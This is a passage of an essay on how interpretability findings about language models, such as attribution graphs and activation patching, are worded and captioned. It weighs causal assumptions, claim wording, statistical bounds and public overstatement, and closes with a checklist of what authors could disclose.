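> This figure shows selected paths from an attribution graph for one prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Boxes are groups of transcoder features that we chose and named by hand. Arrows show direct positive effects in a replacement model with fixed attention. In the original model, replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" (grey). We did not measure how much each path contributes. We left out error nodes and weaker paths.

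The author would still need to add the steering factors and layer ranges, here or beside the boxes. If there is only room for one sentence, it could be: "Swapping 'Texas' for 'California' features changes the answer on this prompt, but the graph also has a direct path from 'Dallas' that we did not test separately." This is slightly longer than the loose caption, but it still mentions the shortcut.

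### Why a successful test may not single out a mechanism

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers often confuse validation, which shows what changed when they intervened, with identification, which explains why that change points to the proposed mechanism rather than another. Identification always depends on assumptions.

Lin and Liu take the distinction from economics. An economist who claims that a training scheme raised people's wages has to explain why the people who joined are comparable with those who didn't. If the two groups aren't comparable, the difference in wages could have another cause, however precisely the economist measured it. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to state their assumptions in the same way, without asking them to adopt any particular economic method.

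For activation patching, they list three:

1. The parts under study include all the routes by which the model produces the behaviour.
2. Patching doesn't switch on a route that is normally dormant.
3. The score measures the behaviour that the researcher cares about.

The second assumption can fail. Lin and Liu describe work by Makelov and colleagues (2024), who patched what seemed to be the right direction in a model's activations and got the expected change in behaviour. Activating a perpendicular direction in the same small subspace produced the same change, so the first result hadn't shown that the model relied on the first direction.

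The Dallas swap depends on similar assumptions. One is that the "California" features carry the identity of the state and little else. Another is that they act through a pathway the model normally uses for this question, not one that becomes active only when someone injects a state at high strength. Both are plausible, but the model's answer of "Sacramento" doesn't prove either. An author could test the second by lowering the injection to the features' normal strength and reporting whether the answer still changes.

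A figure whose boxes are features also assumes that the dictionary reflects how the model's computation naturally divides. Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. If the boxes depend on dictionary size, an experiment on one set of boxes can show that they affect the answer, but not that the computation naturally divides that way.

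### How often papers state their assumptions

Lin and Liu first audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. The coder judged that the researchers in five papers had treated a validation score as causal support without separating it from identification, and that those in three others had done so in part. The two exceptions were written mainly to criticise the methods.

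This is useful evidence that the omission is common in well-known work, but it can't show how common it is in the field. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. At least one of their judgements also seems too harsh. They record no test of assumptions in Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 and write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel routes. But Wang and colleagues used their completeness test to look for such routes, and they reported where their circuit failed it.

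The second audit covered 30 papers, and its two coders also found no section dedicated to assumptions. However, they worked only from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Few abstracts would mention such a section even if the paper had one, so a count of zero was close to guaranteed. The zero from the ten-paper audit is more informative because that coder also searched the main texts.

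The coders often disagreed as well. Lin and Liu report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.56 for the type of claim in the abstract, 0.43 for whether a validation score stood in for identification, and only 0.26 for whether the paper disclosed its assumptions. They counted either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers as using a validation score in place of identification, depending on how they resolved the disagreements.

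Lin and Liu think the low agreement strengthens their case, because clear statements of assumptions would have been easy to code. Unclear statements may be part of the reason for the low agreement, but unclear coding rules or a lack of information in the abstracts could also have caused it.

Their main argument is that an experiment can't rule out an explanation that predicts the same result, which is true however many papers make this mistake. They recommend that authors say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. The main text should then list the assumptions, say how each could fail or how the authors tested it, and explain what would change if it were false.

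One objection is that authors would soon copy the same paragraph into every paper. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should distinguish real assumptions from boilerplate, though this would be hard to enforce. A statement tied to a particular arrow would be harder to copy. For example, "The swap assumes that the 'California' features act through the same heads as 'Texas'" is only useful in one figure, and another researcher could check it.

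### Choosing a verb that fits the experiment

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, address the same problem through the wording of claims. They use Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, whose three levels are often called rungs. Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself justify a claim on a higher one.

| Rung | Example question |
|---|---|
| Association | Are "Texas" features active when the model answers "Austin"? |
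| Intervention | Does changing these features change the answers, on average over a set of prompts? |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, would the model have given another answer without "Texas"? |

Researchers can answer only the first question by recording activations, but they can answer the second with ablation and patching. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, because the researcher has to specify what would have stayed the same.

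It seems possible to test a narrowly worded claim about what a neural network would have done. A doctor can't rerun a patient's illness without the drug, but a researcher can rerun the Dallas prompt with the "Texas" features set to zero. Because the weights and input stay the same, the result shows what the model would have output after that edit. Concluding what it would have output "without Texas" is much harder, since the features may carry only part of the information about the state, or other information as well.

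Joshi and colleagues are more convincing on the difference between "a circuit" and "the circuit". Patching can show that changing certain parts is sufficient to change a behaviour, but not that those parts are necessary or that no other set would work equally well. This matters in practice, since Chen and colleagues found many circuits for the GPT-2 name task. An author who has run one search should write "a circuit", unless "the circuit" clearly refers back to the one in the figure.

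To see how often wording goes beyond the evidence, one study compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. A claim had a gap if its wording implied a higher rung than its method could reach. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% had a gap. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%, compared with 35% for applied work. The rate was about the same in abstracts (53.3%) as in the rest of the text (52.9%), so lack of space is probably not the main cause.

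These numbers are uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 did the original coding with human oversight, and seven language models then recoded the claims. In the recoding, the share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues also counted hedged claims such as "may encode" as unhedged, to measure what a hurried reader might take away. They warn against using the results as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

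Verbs such as "encodes" can be ambiguous. In the coding rules, "encodes" marks the counterfactual rung, but in the same paper's closing checklist, "X encodes Y" is an example of an association. If specialists in causal language can use the word both ways, a caption writer can't expect readers to know which sense is meant. It is safer to describe the experiment, as in "suppressing these features lowers the probability of 'Austin'", than to choose between "encodes", "represents" and "computes".

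### Statistical guarantees for intervention tests

A caption that reports a result over many prompts should include the uncertainty. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a way to calculate it even if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good enough.

The author first has to state which prompts and which interventions the average covers. Each test then gets a score from 0 to 1. For patching, the score can be the share of the original behaviour that the patch restores:

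recovery = (patched − altered) / (original − altered).

If the gap between two logits is 4 on the original sentence, 0 on an altered one and 3 after patching, the recovery is 0.75. Asiaee sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

If the author fixes the number of tests n in advance, a standard bound known as Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of

√(log(2/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the permitted chance that the interval misses the true average. With δ at 5%, a margin of 0.05 requires 738 tests.

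The guarantee fails if the researcher checks the result after every few tests and stops when it looks favourable, because each check is another chance to be misled. Asiaee's simplest remedy divides the 5% among all possible stopping points. After 2,000 tests, this widens the margin from about 0.03 to 0.07.

A more efficient version works like a series of bets against each possible value of the average. If a value is correct, there is at most a 5% chance that the bets against it will ever multiply the starting money by 20. The method rules out a value once the bets against it have grown that much. In Asiaee's experiments on GPT-2, this reduced the margin after 2,000 tests to about 0.005.

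Those tests used the name task. Restoring 13 heads recovered an average of 97.2% of the behaviour, and restoring just three recovered 96.4%. The method took 102 tests to certify a recovery of at least 90% for the 13-head circuit and 110 for the three-head circuit.

An author therefore can't use such a certificate to decide which diagram to draw. The three heads are name movers, so restoring their output restores the answer but doesn't show how the model chose the name. Asiaee acknowledges that the method addresses estimation, not identification, so Lin and Liu's objection applies even when the margin of error is very small.

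The limit at 1 can also hide a problem, because it would make a score well over 100%, like the one Miller and colleagues found for the GPT-2 name circuit, look like a perfect recovery. An author who applies the limit should also report how many scores were above 1 beforehand.

The choice of interventions can change the conclusion. Asiaee compressed a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then swapped internal values between images in both the original and compressed versions. The two versions agreed in 99% of tests when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%. Calling the compressed network "99% faithful" would be misleading without stating the 10% chance of swapping.

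Asiaee also recommends a correction for researchers who test several candidates and report the best. The simplest is to divide the permitted error by the number of candidates. A researcher who tries five end layers for an intervention could do the same, allowing a 1% error for each instead of 5%.

Methods for estimating sampling error, such as confidence intervals, are useful only for claims about a population of prompts. Repeating the Dallas swap with the same settings would give the same internal result each time, so there is no sampling error to estimate. A confidence interval is relevant when the author wants to say how often such swaps work on questions about capitals.

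### Hypotheses, existence proofs and public claims

Lindsey and colleagues have a reasonable reply to much of this criticism. They offer their graphs as hypotheses and their case studies as existence proofs, not as complete accounts of the model. Someone who claims only that a two-step path exists doesn't have to rule out every other path, but they still need causal evidence that the original model uses this one.

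It also works only if the most visible wording stays within those limits, and much of it does. Ameisen and colleagues make clear in their abstract that the graphs trace steps in a replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues introduce the Dallas example by saying that two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut. In a diagram explaining their method, they warn that the percentages are invented for illustration.

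The introduction to "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" says that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" uses several reasoning steps internally, but a set of selected successes can't show how often it does so. The paper also says that the replacement model's decision to say "Austin" "hinges on" the chain through Texas. It correctly attributes the decision to the replacement model, but "hinges on" suggests that the answer would fail without the chain, and the same graph contains a shortcut that bypasses Texas.

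Anthropic's public version, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), leaves out the shortcut. It says that Claude combines independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response", and the caption describes Claude as "first extracting the state that Dallas is located in, and then identifying its capital". The post warns that the method captures only a fraction of the computation and may introduce artefacts. But that warning comes well before the Dallas example, and readers wouldn't learn from it that the researchers had found evidence of a more direct path on this prompt.

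Outside accounts make the same omission. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the model took steps "rather than predicting 'Austin' directly". VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* describes the swap as "confirming the causal relationship". The swap does confirm that the injected features affect the answer, but it doesn't confirm the step from Dallas to Texas.

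Šekrst and Geld describe a similar change in the coverage of natural language autoencoders, a later method that turns a model's internal states into English descriptions. They found the technical paper careful, but Anthropic's announcement described the method as turning Claude's "thoughts" into text, and news reports repeated this. They worry that a regulator who reads only such coverage could treat a generated description as testimony about what a model was thinking.

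The "existence proof" defence works fairly well for the technical papers, with a few lapses, but poorly for the public post. The caption matters more than a limitations section because people often copy a figure without the surrounding text. If the shortcut is important enough to mention in the paper, it should be in the figure or its caption.

### What to disclose

A reader can judge a published figure by finding the arrow on which the main claim depends and looking for the evidence behind that arrow. If the paper doesn't describe an experiment on it, the reader should treat it as computed only. Authors can make this much easier by disclosing the following, in the caption where possible and otherwise in a note beside the interactive graph:

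1. Name the model and the units. For features, include the type and size of the dictionary, and say whether each box belongs to one token position.
2. Define the arrows. State whether they show weights, patching effects or attributions, which model they describe, and how the drawing shows sign and size.
3. Give the node and edge thresholds and any earlier limit on the search. Mention any arrow in the main story that disappears at a nearby threshold.
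4. Explain how features came to share a box. Give the number in each box, who or what named it, and whether that happened before the experiments.
5. List what the drawing leaves out, especially error nodes, attention, suppressed features and rival paths. Include their share of the influence where it is known.
6. Report how many prompts you tried, how you chose them, and how many gave a graph you could interpret.
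7. For each intervention, give the arrow or path it tested, the steering factor, the layer range, the replacement value and the result. Say how many settings you tried before choosing these, and what the result was when you set the features to zero.
8. Include the predictions that failed and the arrows that you did not test. State the main assumption behind any causal claim and a result that would count against it.
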